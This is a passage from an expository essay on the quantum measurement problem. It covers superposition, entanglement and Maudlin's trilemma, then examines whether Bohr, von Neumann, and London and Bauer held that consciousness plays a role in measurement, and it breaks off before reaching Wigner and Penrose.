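# Consciousness and quantum measurement: Bohr, Wigner and Penrose

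## The measurement problem and three claims about observers

Quantum mechanics is the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. For most experiments, it predicts only the probability of each possible result, yet each run yields a single result. The measurement problem is the question of how that single result comes about if the instruments, and the people who read them, obey the same quantum laws as the atoms. Physicists have argued over it for almost a century without agreeing on an answer.

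Some proposed answers give a role to the observer, or to the observer's mind. Three physicists dominate this side of the debate: Niels Bohr, the Dane who helped to found the theory; Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-American Nobel laureate; and Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist. The ideas attributed to them differ a good deal, and understanding how requires a little physics.

### One system, two states

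An ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid, with three hydrogen atoms forming the base and a nitrogen atom either above or below it. Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti (2025) use this molecule in *The Quantum Measurement Problem* as their running example of a system with two states, written |up⟩ and |down⟩. The brackets are notation for a quantum state, the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible result of any experiment on the system.

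Besides |up⟩ and |down⟩, the theory allows weighted sums of the two, such as

0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩

Such a sum is a superposition. The weights 0.6 and 0.8 come from *Quantum computing for the very curious*, Matuschak and Nielsen's online introduction to the mathematics. Weights can also be negative or complex, but the squares of their sizes must add up to 1, as they do here (0.36 + 0.64 = 1).

Popular accounts often describe this molecule as up and down "simultaneously", which Matuschak and Nielsen call word salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* points out that any state is a superposition of other states, in infinitely many ways. Superpositions are therefore not a special class of states, and the word only means something relative to a property, in this case the position of the nitrogen atom.

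The textbook theory has two separate rules for how a state changes over time, as Hance and Hossenfelder (2022) stress. While nobody measures the molecule, its state follows the Schrödinger equation. This change is smooth and deterministic, so the state now fixes the state at any later time. It is also linear, so each part of a superposition evolves as it would alone and keeps its weight. For example, a process that turns |up⟩ into |down⟩ and |down⟩ into |up⟩ also turns 0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩ into 0.6|down⟩ + 0.8|up⟩. The squared weights always add up to 1. Physicists call this kind of change unitary evolution.

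The other rule applies to measurement. The probability of a result is the squared size of its weight, which is called the Born rule, after Max Born. A measurement of the nitrogen's position therefore gives "up" with probability 0.36 and "down" with probability 0.64. If a thousand molecules in this state are measured, about 360 will turn out up, and nothing in the state determines which ones. If a measurement gives "up" and the experimenter immediately repeats it, the result is "up" again. So after the first result physicists replace the superposition with |up⟩, a sudden, random change called collapse, or state reduction.

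If a quantum state only records what someone knows about a system, collapse is an ordinary update of that knowledge. If the state is something physical, collapse is a physical event, and we can ask when it happens and what triggers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that mixing up these two views causes considerable confusion. The mix-up is very common in arguments about the observer.

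### What happens to the pointer

A measuring instrument consists of atoms, so it ought to obey the Schrödinger equation too. Suppose it has a pointer that starts at "ready" and that it works properly. Given a molecule that is up, the pointer moves to "UP"; given one that is down, it moves to "DOWN":

|up⟩|ready⟩ → |up⟩|"UP"⟩

|down⟩|ready⟩ → |down⟩|"DOWN"⟩

Now feed in the superposition. Linearity leaves no choice about what follows, since each part evolves as it would alone and keeps its weight:

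(0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩)|ready⟩ → 0.6|up⟩|"UP"⟩ + 0.8|down⟩|"DOWN"⟩

The molecule and the pointer are now entangled, which means that no pair of separate states, one for each, can reproduce their joint state. The pointer's position matches the nitrogen's perfectly, but neither position has a single value, so the pointer has not settled on a reading.

Making the instrument bigger does not solve the problem. Genovese (2018), in *Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics and the measurement problem*, applies the same reasoning to Schrödinger's cat. An apparatus opens a bottle of poison if the measurement gives one result and leaves it shut if it gives the other. The same linear rule gives a sum of two parts, one with a living cat and one with a dead cat.

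### Why this is not ordinary ignorance

The weights might seem only to express our uncertainty about which single reading the pointer shows. Quantum theory describes that kind of situation as a mixture. For example, a machine might produce molecules with the nitrogen definitely up 36 per cent of the time and definitely down 64 per cent of the time, without anyone checking which is which. Measuring the nitrogen's position gives "up" 36 per cent of the time for both this mixture and the superposition, so this measurement cannot distinguish them, however often it is repeated.

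What can separate them is a measurement whose results depend on both parts at once. Take these two combinations, which for ammonia happen to be states of definite energy:

|+⟩ = (|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2

|−⟩ = (|up⟩ − |down⟩)/√2

For the superposition, the weight of |+⟩ is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2, or about 0.99, and its square is 0.98, so the result "+" occurs 98 per cent of the time. In the mixture, every molecule is definitely up or definitely down, and both kinds give "+" 50 per cent of the time, so the mixture does too. Changing the sign of one weight in the superposition, to give 0.6|up⟩ − 0.8|down⟩, lowers the probability of "+" to 2 per cent but leaves the probabilities of "up" and "down" unchanged.

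In a superposition, the weights add or cancel before they are squared to give probabilities, and this is called interference. If the system is instead in one definite state that we don't know, we average the probabilities themselves, which can't cancel because they are never negative. A measurement that keeps the two parts apart depends only on the squares of the weights, which are the same in both cases, so only interference can distinguish a superposition from an unknown fact.

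The standard demonstration sends particles one after another through two slits towards a screen. The hits form alternating bands of many and few, not the sum of two single-slit patterns that would appear if each particle went through one slit or the other. Experimenters have since run the same kind of test on much larger objects. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (2025) reports interference of sodium particles that can each contain more than 7,000 atoms, with masses above 170,000 dalton (a dalton is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom). *On the Classical Limit of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) concludes from this that the superposition principle still holds for objects this massive. That seems right for these nanoparticles, but Genovese takes something like 10²⁴ particles as typical of a macroscopic body, so an ordinary pointer contains about 10²⁰ times as many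 particles as they do.

Once the pointer has become entangled with the molecule, a "+" measurement on the molecule alone gives 50 per cent, exactly as the mixture would. The theory still predicts interference for the pair, but only a measurement on molecule and pointer together, one that recombines both parts of the joint state, would bring back the 98 per cent. Nobody can do that with a real pointer, because air molecules and light strike it all the time. The entangled pointer therefore passes every feasible test for being in one unknown position, but this does not settle whether it actually is in one.

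### Three statements that cannot all hold

The philosopher Maudlin (1995), in *Three Measurement Problems*, gave the difficulty its sharpest form. He listed three statements, each of which looks reasonable:

1. The quantum state is complete: it specifies, directly or indirectly, all the physical properties of a system.
2. The quantum state always evolves linearly, as under the Schrödinger equation.
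3. Measurements have single results: at the end the pointer shows "UP" and not "DOWN", or the reverse.

These claims cannot all be true. If evolution is always linear, the measurement ends in the entangled sum. If the state is also complete, there is no fact about the pointer beyond that sum, which contains both readings. So the pointer does not show one reading rather than the other.

Maudlin's argument used equal weights, which give neither reading an advantage. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, stipulating that the pointer shows "DOWN" because its weight is larger does not solve the problem. Every such measurement would then give "DOWN", while the Born rule predicts "UP" 36 per cent of the time. No other stipulation can rescue the three statements either. If the state is complete and evolves deterministically, two experiments that start in the same state must end in the same way, but real experiments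 do not always do so.

Maudlin had already explained why ignorance is not a fair description even if the surroundings turn the superposition into a mixture. The mechanism people usually have in mind is decoherence, the practical loss of interference through entanglement with the surroundings. The mixture contains both readings, just as the superposition did. We can be ignorant of which reading is real only if one of them is, and the first two statements together rule that out.

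At least one of these assumptions must be given up, and the main families of theory differ over which. In the physicist David Bohm's theory, particles have definite positions that the quantum state leaves out, so the state is not complete. Collapse theories give up linear evolution. Many-worlds theories, which go back to Hugh Everett in 1957, give up single results, since both readings occur in different branches of the world. Maudlin thought this makes the Born rule meaningless, since it is hard to say what "36 per cent" means if both results are certain to happen. Everett's followers have worked on replies, and the dispute is still open. Views that treat the state as only a record of knowledge belong in the same family as Bohm's theory, since they also deny that the state is a complete physical description.

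In the textbook theory, a quantum state evolves linearly until a measurement collapses it, but the theory doesn't specify when a measurement occurs. Maudlin compared it to a law under which evolution is linear except when it is cloudy, with no account of how many clouds are needed or what kind. Observers enter the debate because the theory uses "measurement" as a physical condition without defining it.

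### Two meanings of "observer"

An observer may be a recording device, meaning anything that ends up with a lasting trace of the result, such as a photographic plate or a particle counter. Or it may be a conscious being who becomes aware of the result. The distinction makes no difference in everyday laboratory talk, but it matters a great deal for the measurement problem. Suppose a counter in a locked room registers the ammonia molecule at noon, and a physicist reads the counter at one o'clock. If recording devices bring about collapse, there has been a single result since noon. If it takes a conscious being, the counter and its printout were part of a superposition for an hour. An interference measurement on the whole contents of the room could in principle show which view is right, so the disagreement is about more than words, though no such measurement is remotely practical.

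Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, call a being conscious if it has experience, meaning that its existence feels like something from the inside. The word has this meaning throughout what follows. Consciousness in this sense does not require intelligence or language, and storing a picture does not make a camera conscious. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, also start from subjective experience, but they add a sense of self, choice and the control of voluntary behaviour. Those additions matter for the role Penrose gives consciousness.

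### Three claims

**A quantum description must refer to the conditions of observation.** The ammonia example shows a possible motivation for this claim. An apparatus that measures "up or down" excludes one that measures "+ or −", and a molecule in the state |up⟩ has no definite value for the second measurement. To talk sensibly about results, one has to say which apparatus is in place. Tomaz and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which any experiment must be described in the language of classical physics, although the apparatus consists of quantum particles. The claim does not involve minds or a physical process of collapse. Writers usually associate it with Bohr, but this needs to be checked against his texts.

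**Consciousness causes collapse.** The consciousness-collapse thesis holds that linear evolution really does fail in the world, and that this happens when a conscious experience occurs. It thus supplies the definite condition for collapse that the textbook theory lacks. Chalmers and McQueen count that in its favour, along with the role it gives consciousness in the physical world. The thesis is usually associated with Wigner because of an essay he published in 1961.

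**Collapse gives rise to consciousness.** On this view, which is associated with Penrose, collapse happens spontaneously, without needing an observer, and produces conscious experience when it happens in a suitably organised way. Hameroff and Penrose hold that conscious moments are events of quantum state reduction, which the brain has evolved to orchestrate.

Evidence can count against one of these claims without counting against another. Proof that quantum states never physically collapse would refute both Wigner's claim and Penrose's, but not the claim about conditions of observation. An experiment that detected a state collapsing inside a sealed apparatus, with no conscious being involved, would refute Wigner's claim that consciousness causes collapse and establish part of what Penrose's claim requires.

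Published arguments sometimes blur these differences. *Quantum mechanics needs no consciousness (and the other way around)* (2010) describes the idea that collapse explains consciousness as a "symmetrical" counterpart of the idea that consciousness causes collapse, and suggests that von Neumann and Wigner, among others, implicitly assumed it. It then argues that evidence against a role for consciousness in collapse would make quantum explanations of consciousness considerably less attractive. That argument is fair against a theory that equates consciousness with collapse, but not against Penrose's, in which collapse does not depend on consciousness. Some accounts also confuse Bohr's position with Wigner's, listing both among those who believed that conscious observation collapses the quantum state.

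## What Bohr wrote about observation and the observer

Bohr's papers support the claim that a quantum description must refer to the conditions of observation, but they don't make consciousness a condition of measurement. In one of them, Bohr flatly denied that an observer can influence the result. People understandably confuse him with Wigner, because Bohr wrote about observation for thirty years, liked to compare atomic physics with psychology, and was hard to follow.

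Three texts matter most for Bohr's view of observation. He first presented it in a lecture at Como, Italy, in September 1927, which he published as *The quantum postulate and the recent development of atomic theory* (1928). He discussed it again in *Discussions with Einstein on Epistemological Problems in Atomic Physics* (1949), his account of a long debate with Albert Einstein, who thought quantum mechanics incomplete. He reprinted that account, with lectures from the 1930s and 1950s, in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge* (1958).

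### Complementarity

We can watch a billiard ball without noticeably moving it, but any observation of an electron involves an interaction too large to ignore. In the Como lecture, Bohr worked through the example of observing an electron with a microscope, following his colleague Werner Heisenberg.

Light of wavelength λ bounces off the electron into a lens, which accepts light from a cone of directions. If ε is the sine of half the cone's angle, the image locates the electron to within about λ/2ε. The light also kicks the electron. Each quantum of light has momentum h/λ, where h is Planck's constant, and nobody can tell where in the cone it entered the lens. The sideways part of the kick is therefore uncertain by about 2εh/λ. Multiplying the two uncertainties gives

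(λ/2ε) × (2εh/λ) = h

A wider lens or a shorter wavelength gives a sharper position and a less certain momentum.

Bohr pointed out that if we knew the size of the kick, we could allow for it and still give the electron an exact position and momentum. But the microscope is subject to the same limit as the electron. If we measure its recoil precisely enough to find the size of the kick, we no longer know exactly where the microscope is, and we can't use it to locate the electron.

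In the 1949 account he made the point with drawings of slotted plates, each of which could be bolted to the bench or left free to move, but not both. A bolted plate has a known position, so a particle passing through its slit does too, but any momentum the particle gives the plate passes into the bench and can't be measured. A plate that is free to move reveals that momentum, but its own position is then uncertain.

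Bohr called the two kinds of information complementary. Each requires an apparatus that prevents us from getting the other, so we can't combine them into a single picture of the electron. Both are still real knowledge of the electron, and together they are all there is to know about it. For the ammonia molecule, "up or down" and "+ or −" are related in the same way. The experimenter's mind plays no role beyond deciding which apparatus to build.

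Until the mid-1930s Bohr often wrote that measurement disturbs the object. The philosopher Jan Faye reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Copenhagen Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* that Bohr gave this up after Einstein and two colleagues published a thought experiment in 1935. Saying that measurement disturbs an electron suggests that the electron already had an exact position and momentum, and that the instrument changed one of them. Bohr came to think that such values have no meaning apart from an experiment that could measure them. In his later essays he also warned against saying that measurements create the properties of atoms, a phrase that would fit the consciousness-collapse thesis.

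### Why instruments need a classical description

Bohr's most criticised doctrine is that we must describe measuring instruments using classical physics, the physics of Newton and Maxwell. Erwin Schrödinger wrote to Bohr in October 1935 that he could not understand the basis for this conviction. Camilleri and Schlosshauer (2015), in *Niels Bohr as Philosopher of Experiment*, reconstruct Bohr's argument from that exchange and from his papers.

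Bohr defined an experiment as something whose procedure and result we can report to other people. To do so, we have to say where the parts of the apparatus stood, when the shutters opened and where the mark appeared. These are statements about position and time, and classical physics is a more precise form of the ordinary language we use to make them. If a colleague reported only that the plate was in a superposition of a spot on the left and a spot on the right, we would not have learned a result.

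The argument also requires that we can tell the object and the instrument apart, because a measurement is supposed to give information about the object. In quantum mechanics, their interaction leaves them entangled, like the ammonia molecule and its pointer, so neither has a state of its own. To read the pointer as a record of the molecule, we have to treat the pointer as a separate thing with a definite position, as a classical description does.

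The doctrine concerns how we use an instrument, not what it is made of. Camilleri and Schlosshauer borrow the example of a mercury thermometer from the philosopher Peter Kroes. A physicist can treat it as a piece of glass and mercury that obeys physical laws, or as a device for measuring temperature. Bohr accepted that laboratory instruments can be treated in both ways. At a conference in Warsaw in 1938, he granted that one may include a measuring device in the quantum description. For the purpose of the measurement, however, the quantum treatment must then be equivalent to the classical one.

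### Closed phenomena and irreversible amplification

An electron becomes observable when it sets off a much larger process, such as a discharge in a counter or a chemical change that leaves a spot on a photographic plate. Bohr called this irreversible amplification. The effect grows from atomic to everyday size and doesn't undo itself.

Bohr came to reserve the word "phenomenon" for an observation together with the whole apparatus that produced it. Such a phenomenon is "closed" because it ends in a permanent record. Bohr held that quantum mechanics has a well-defined application only to closed phenomena. It gives the probability that an electron will leave a spot in a given place, but no account of what the electron was doing on the way.

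This implies that, for Bohr, the phenomenon in the locked room closes at noon, when the counter registers the molecule, and that the physicist who reads the counter at one o'clock adds nothing to it. Faye makes the same point about Schrödinger's cat, which for Bohr would be dead or alive long before anyone opened the box.

Bohr did not write about collapse. He took the quantum state to be a symbolic tool for calculating probabilities, so a change in the state needs no physical cause. (Faye notes that a few scholars disagree with this reading.) Bohr's view requires him to reject the first of Maudlin's three statements, that the state specifies all the physical properties of a system. The spot on the plate is a physical fact, but the state gives only its probability. Bohr would have disliked calling this incompleteness, because he thought a more detailed description was impossible in principle.

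### The passages that suggest a role for the mind

Some of Bohr's sentences, read out of context, seem to give the mind a role in measurement. In the Como lecture he said, "Ultimately every observation can of course be reduced to our sense perceptions." But in the next sentence he called it "a question of convenience" where in each case one brings in the concept of observation. Later in the lecture he treated the eye the same way as photographic plates and cloud chambers, and argued that tracing an observation back to our sensations makes no difference to the uncertainty about the object. If perception completed the measurement, the point at which one brings in observation could hardly be a matter of convenience.

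Bohr's comparisons with psychology are more elaborate. In a 1938 talk to anthropologists, he said that when we try to analyse an emotion, we hardly have it any longer. Feeling an emotion and examining it exclude each other, much as measuring position excludes measuring momentum. He also held that in introspection we cannot sharply separate an experience from our awareness of it. But he did not intend "to suggest any closer relation between atomic physics and psychology", and at the end of the talk he worried that he had been obscure.

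Bohr also wrote that in psychology the line between subject and object moves. When someone wonders why they did something, part of what they normally call "myself" becomes the thing they are examining. In his physics, the corresponding line separates the object from the instrument and does not involve the mind.

Bohr took the comparison furthest in a 1954 lecture for Columbia University's bicentennial. He suggested that conscious experiences resemble physical observations because memory can retain them, and he concluded that each one corresponds to an irreversible recording in the nervous system. Here he used physical registration to help explain consciousness, whereas the consciousness-collapse thesis holds that registration depends on consciousness. In the same lecture he insisted that complementarity involves no departure from "our position as detached observers of nature".

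The word "observer" causes confusion. Bohr often drew a parallel with relativity, in which the order of two distant events can depend on the observer. In relativity, the word means a frame of reference, a set of rulers and clocks moving in a certain way, and no person has to be present.

### Heisenberg and Pauli

In his 1949 account, Bohr recalled a 1927 discussion in which Heisenberg proposed describing the individual result as a choice by the observer. Bohr objected that it is "certainly not possible for the observer to influence the events" that may appear once the experiment is set up.

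Bohr and Heisenberg disagreed again in 1935, this time about the cut, the place in a description where the observed system ends and the observer's side begins. Heisenberg argued that one could shift the cut far towards the observer without changing any prediction. Bohr replied in September that he did not see why this freedom mattered so much. He thought that the nature of the problem fixes the cut for a given experiment, and that changing how the instruments are used changes the phenomenon. According to Camilleri and Schlosshauer, they never settled the matter, and Heisenberg was still describing the disagreement in a letter of 1975. The dispute bears on consciousness because, if the cut can keep moving towards the observer, the mind may seem the only place it can stop. Von Neumann's treatment of instruments made this possibility explicit.

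The historian Don Howard has argued that Heisenberg largely invented "the Copenhagen interpretation" as a single doctrine in 1955, and that readers then attributed Heisenberg's emphasis on the observer to Bohr. The letters of 1935 make this plausible. But unlike Wigner, Heisenberg rejected the suggestion that a conscious observer plays an essential part in measurement, and in 1955 he stressed that no instrument is ever isolated from the rest of the world.

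Wolfgang Pauli, another close colleague, disliked Bohr's phrase about detached observers. He wrote to Bohr in February 1955 that the detached observer was an ideal of classical physics, whereas in quantum mechanics an observation creates a new situation. But he agreed that the observer cannot influence the result once the apparatus is in place.

Scholars still disagree about whether Bohr was a realist, how much Kant influenced him, and what a classical description involves. Howard reconstructs a classical description as treating the system as a mixture suited to the particular experiment, and concedes that this goes beyond Bohr's own words. Camilleri and Schlosshauer think the reconstruction is unnecessary. None of these disputes is about consciousness, which has no role in Bohr's account of measurement as Howard, Faye and Camilleri read it.

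### Wheeler's questionnaire

John Archibald Wheeler, who knew Bohr well and held similar views, came to suspect that Bohr had changed his mind, as Freire (2005) recounts in *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy in the Research on the Foundations of Quantum Physics*. Wheeler was also close to Wigner, his colleague at Princeton. On 25 February 1977, he wrote to Bohr's son Aage, also a physicist. He had the impression, "perhaps mistaken", that Niels Bohr had once thought irreversible amplification was enough for an observation, but had later moved towards the idea that nothing counts as an observation until it enters consciousness. Wheeler admitted that he could find no document to support this.

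No answer came. On 2 May Wheeler asked a friend in Copenhagen, John Hopfield, to go through a questionnaire with Aage Bohr. One question was whether Niels Bohr had changed his position from "Measurement requires irreversible act of amplification" to something closer to Wigner's. The possible answers were yes, no and "question ill defined".

Aage Bohr replied to Wheeler on 16 May, referring him to the answers on the form. He explained that his father had wanted the definition of a phenomenon to include the detector, and had even advocated reserving the word for processes that are closed in this sense. He did not think his father meant that observation has to affect the processes behind the phenomenon. Freire reads the reply as confirming the interpretation that Léon Rosenfeld, Niels Bohr's former assistant, had defended against Wigner in the 1960s.

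A son's recollection fifteen years after his father's death would not be decisive alone, but this one agrees with Bohr's lectures of the 1950s, when a late change of mind ought to show. Wheeler had also looked for contrary evidence and found none. In a later letter to *Discover*, he cited Bohr in support of the view that inanimate matter can complete the process.

### Which systems count as instruments?

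Wheeler recalled that Wigner used to respond to talk of irreversible registration by asking, "What means irreversible?" Wheeler conceded that irreversibility is a matter of degree. Undoing a spot on a photographic plate is extremely hard, but the Schrödinger equation allows it. The most serious complaint against Bohr's position is that he never specified how much amplification is enough, or which systems count as instruments.

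Bohr usually appealed to the weight of the instruments, which he wrote are "sufficiently heavy to permit the quantum to be neglected" in describing them. Hugh Everett, the originator of the many-worlds theory, complained in a 1957 letter that this was a "flatly asserted dogma". He argued that it does not follow from the wave equation, so Bohr's school would have to add it as a separate postulate. The argument about the pointer supports him, since it holds for a pointer of any weight. In *How Bohr's Copenhagen interpretation is realist and solves the measurement problem*, Krishnan (2023) quotes Dürr and Lazarovici, who dismiss the whole approach. They argue that everything consists of atoms, so the world cannot divide into a classical part and a quantum part.

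Bohr's defenders answer that "instrument" describes a body's role in an experiment. The microscope is an instrument while we use it to locate the electron, and becomes an object of study when we try to measure its recoil. A body that did not allow a classical description would be useless as an instrument, so Bohr needs no boundary between two kinds of matter. Krishnan goes further and argues that the measurement problem disappears, because the quantum state is a symbolic description and only the recorded result represents the world.

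This answers Dürr and Lazarovici's objection but not Everett's. It explains why physicists need bodies that behave classically, but not why such bodies exist. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a devoted follower of Bohr, conceded this in 1968, saying that Bohr was "essentially right" but "did not know why". Decoherence has since supplied much of the explanation, but Camilleri and Schlosshauer call it only a partial solution, and Maudlin's point about ignorance still applies to it.

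Defining an instrument by its use raises another problem. Suppose a particle left a track in a rock before there were any people. By Bohr's test of permanent marks, something was registered then, but nobody was using the rock as an instrument. His defenders can sensibly reply that the track was there all along and only became evidence when a geologist studied it. But that is a claim about what happens when nobody is doing an experiment, and Bohr preferred not to make such claims.

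## From instrument to observer: von Neumann, London and Bauer

In 1935 Heisenberg claimed that one can move the cut towards the observer without changing any prediction. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, had already proved this in the last chapter of *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (1932). That chapter follows a measurement from the instrument through the eye and brain to the observer's perception. Von Neumann did not write that consciousness causes collapse, but many physicists have credited him with the idea because of this chapter. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer came closer to saying this in a 1939 pamphlet, which scholars read in two quite different ways.

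### Processes 1 and 2

Von Neumann numbered the textbook theory's two rules. He applied process 1, collapse, whenever a measurement takes place, and process 2, unitary evolution, the rest of the time. He stated both as changes to a large collection of systems. For example, if a thousand ammonia molecules are all in the state 0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩, process 2 carries them all to the same new state, and a suitable further interaction can bring them back. Under process 1, a measurement of the nitrogen's position turns the collection into a mixture of up and down molecules. Von Neumann showed that this change raises the collection's entropy, a measure of its disorder, and that no sequence of the two processes can undo it.

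He also asked why process 1 is necessary. A measurement temporarily brings a system into contact with an instrument, and process 2 ought to cover that like any other interaction. He answered that we observe the molecule only by reading a pointer, so a theory of measurement has to describe the two together and then show that the result agrees with applying process 1 directly to the molecule. That doesn't explain what makes process 1 happen. When he introduced process 1, he wrote that the "how" "remains unexplained for the present" and promised to come back to it.

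In the last chapter, von Neumann rules out the observer as the source of the randomness. Nobody knows an observer's exact physical state before a measurement, and small differences in it might decide the result. Von Neumann replied that the proportions of these starting states depend only on the observer, whereas the proportions of results depend on the molecule. The same observer must find "up" 36 per cent of the time with these molecules and 50 per cent of the time with molecules whose two weights are equal.

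### Perception and its physical counterpart

Von Neumann illustrated the movable cut with someone reading a thermometer. We can stop at the instrument and say that it shows a certain temperature. Or we can calculate how the mercury expands, and say that the observer sees a column of a certain length. We can also follow the light from the column into the eye, and say that the retina registers an image. If we knew enough physiology, we could trace the chemical changes in the optic nerve and brain, and say that the observer perceives those. Each version moves more of the world to the observed side of the cut. But von Neumann argued that the cut has to go somewhere, because otherwise we could never compare the theory with experience, which consists only of observations made by an observer.

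Von Neumann thought that perception belongs to a person's inner life and that we can't reduce it to the physical surroundings. Science nevertheless requires that we can describe it as if it took place in the physical world, by matching each part of it with a physical process in ordinary space. He called this requirement the principle of psycho-physical parallelism. It would fail if the predictions of quantum mechanics depended on whether we counted the retina, for example, as part of the observer or as part of the observed system. He therefore needed to prove that they do not.

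In a footnote, von Neumann credited Bohr with first suggesting, in 1929, that the theory's two kinds of change might be connected with this principle. *Bohr and von Neumann on the universality of quantum mechanics* (Laudisa, 2024) argues that the two men's views of measurement were much closer than people usually think.

### Why the cut can move

For the proof, von Neumann divided the world into the system (I), the instrument (II) and the observer (III). We can apply process 1 where I meets II, which puts the instrument on the observing side. Alternatively, we can let I and II interact by process 2 and apply process 1 where the pair meets III. The two descriptions must give the same statistics for I.

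Let I be the ammonia molecule and II the pointer. In the first description, process 1 acts on the molecule directly and leaves it in |up⟩ with probability 0.36 or |down⟩ with probability 0.64.

In the second description, process 2 first produces the entangled state

0.6|up⟩|"UP"⟩ + 0.8|down⟩|"DOWN"⟩

The observer then reads the pointer, so process 1 acts on the pair and leaves it in |up⟩|"UP"⟩ with probability 0.36 or |down⟩|"DOWN"⟩ with probability 0.64. If we ignore the pointer, the molecule is up or down with the same probabilities as before.

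The descriptions also have to agree about every other measurement on the molecule, including "+ or −". In the first description the molecules are now a mixture, so "+" has probability 0.5. In the second, we can work it out even before the observer looks. Since |up⟩ = (|+⟩ + |−⟩)/√2 and |down⟩ = (|+⟩ − |−⟩)/√2, the part of the entangled state that contains |+⟩ is

|+⟩(0.6|"UP"⟩ + 0.8|"DOWN"⟩)/√2

The weights 0.6 and 0.8 belong to different pointer positions, so we square them before adding: (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5.

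We can repeat the calculation with an eye that responds to the pointer, then with an optic nerve and a brain, and the molecule's statistics stay the same. Von Neumann gave a general proof that, for any measurable quantity with discrete values, some interaction can in principle link the instrument's reading to the system's value. In his example of two heavy particles on a line, the interaction shifts the second particle by a distance equal to the first one's position coordinate.

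### What the proof leaves open

Laudisa (2025), in *Between Myth and History*, follows the philosopher Jeffrey Bub in calling this the solution to a consistency problem. A physicist who switches between the theory's two rules at the pointer will never disagree about the molecule with a colleague who switches at the retina. But both use process 1 at some point. The proof assumes process 1, so it can't explain why collapse happens.

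The proof also doesn't show that the place of collapse makes no physical difference. Its guarantee covers only the molecule, not the pair. A joint test that recombines both parts of the pair's state would give its version of "+" 98 per cent of the time if the pair were still entangled, but only 50 per cent if collapse had already occurred at the pointer. Zwirn (2015) makes the general point in *The Measurement Problem* that the two rules lead to different states for system and apparatus together. So if collapse is a physical event, it happens at a definite place in the chain, and the proof shows only that we can't find that place by examining the molecule.

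### Did von Neumann hold that consciousness causes collapse?

In *The Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (1974), the historian Max Jammer started from von Neumann's statement that process 2 governs the observed part of the world until it interacts with the observing part, when process 1 (collapse) takes over. Jammer inferred that collapses never occur in the observed part, however deep in the observer's body we draw the line between the two, and so "can only occur in his consciousness". Andrew Whitaker wrote in 1996 that von Neumann put full responsibility for collapse on the observer as an "abstract ego". According to Franck Laloë in 2012, von Neumann concluded that we can't formulate quantum mechanics completely and consistently without referring to human consciousness. Wigner had written nearly the same sentence about his own view in 1961.

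Jammer's inference doesn't work. Von Neumann's proof allows us to draw the line almost anywhere from the thermometer to deep inside the brain, so it doesn't single out the furthest position. The "abstract ego" appears in the book as the observer in just one of the possible divisions, the one that treats the eye, nerve and brain as the instrument.

Laudisa argues that von Neumann was agnostic about whether collapse is a physical process and about what causes it. The most direct evidence is von Neumann's admission that the "how" was unexplained, since the later chapter supplies the consistency proof but no cause. Laudisa also points out that everything von Neumann says about consciousness fits into four pages of a book that is 445 pages long in English.

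Laudisa also argues from the freedom to move the cut. If something really collapses during a measurement, it is hard to see how the place where we draw the line can be arbitrary. Laudisa calls this a tension and not quite a contradiction, which seems right, because someone who believed in physical collapse could accept the proof and say that it shows only how hard the collapse is to detect. In 2004 the philosopher Lon Becker went further and argued that von Neumann did not believe in a physical collapse at all.

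Laudisa's indirect evidence is weaker. David Bohm's textbook *Quantum Theory* (1951) treated measurement similarly and dismissed as irrelevant the question of how far into the brain one can push the division. But Bohm mentioned von Neumann only once, as the author of a different treatment. Laudisa also notes that Wigner's 1961 essay did not name von Neumann as a forerunner and cited von Neumann's book only for the movable cut. But in 1962 Wigner and the physicist Henry Margenau cited von Neumann, with London and Bauer, for the view that every measurement is an interaction between an object and an observer.

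The strongest support for the usual reading is the passage where von Neumann calls "the measurement or the related process of the subjective perception" something new relative to the physical environment, which does link measurement with perception. But he immediately requires every perception to have a physical counterpart. This principle of parallelism requires only that the mental and physical sides match, whereas a mind that made quantum states collapse would interfere with the physical side. Laudisa's reading therefore fits the text better than Jammer's.

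### London and Bauer include the observer

London was a German-born physicist who had helped explain chemical bonds and superconductivity. He and Bauer wrote *La théorie de l'observation en mécanique quantique* because they thought physicists behaved a little like sleepwalkers on questions of principle, and because there was no short, simple version of von Neumann's treatment. For many years readers took the pamphlet for a summary of von Neumann.

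It departs from him in one important way. Von Neumann always left the observer, whatever he counted as the observer, out of the calculation. London and Bauer gave the observer a quantum state, on the same footing as the object and the instrument. In the ammonia example, the state after the observer has looked at the pointer is

0.6|up⟩|"UP"⟩|sees "UP"⟩ + 0.8|down⟩|"DOWN"⟩|sees "DOWN"⟩

London and Bauer wrote that the situation has hardly changed for anyone who considers the object, apparatus and observer together from outside. The observer is now entangled with the other two, which were already entangled with each other. This does not yet give a result, since for London and Bauer "a coupling, even with a measuring device, is not yet a measurement".

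The observer's own impression is completely different. For her, only the molecule and the pointer belong to the outside world. She has a special relation to herself, which London and Bauer called the "faculty of introspection", and can keep track of her own state from moment to moment. This "immanent knowledge" entitles her to say "I am in the state *sees 'UP'*", and so to cut the chain of statistical correlations that runs back through the pointer to the molecule. From then on she assigns the molecule the state |up⟩. London added in a note that one could call this act "making objective".

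### Does introspection cause the collapse?

London and Bauer went on to say that "only the consciousness of an 'I'" can separate itself from the old state and set up a "new objectivity" by attributing a new state to the object. They denied that a "mysterious interaction between the apparatus and the object" produces the new state.

On the traditional reading, this means that consciousness causes the definite result. In *Quantum Mechanics and Perspectivalism*, Dieks (2018) attributes this view to London and Bauer, even though they also held that unitary evolution describes the observer from outside. Closer to Truth's *Wigner–von Neumann's Consciousness-Collapse*, an online overview, says they were the first to publish the claim explicitly, and that Wigner later made it famous.

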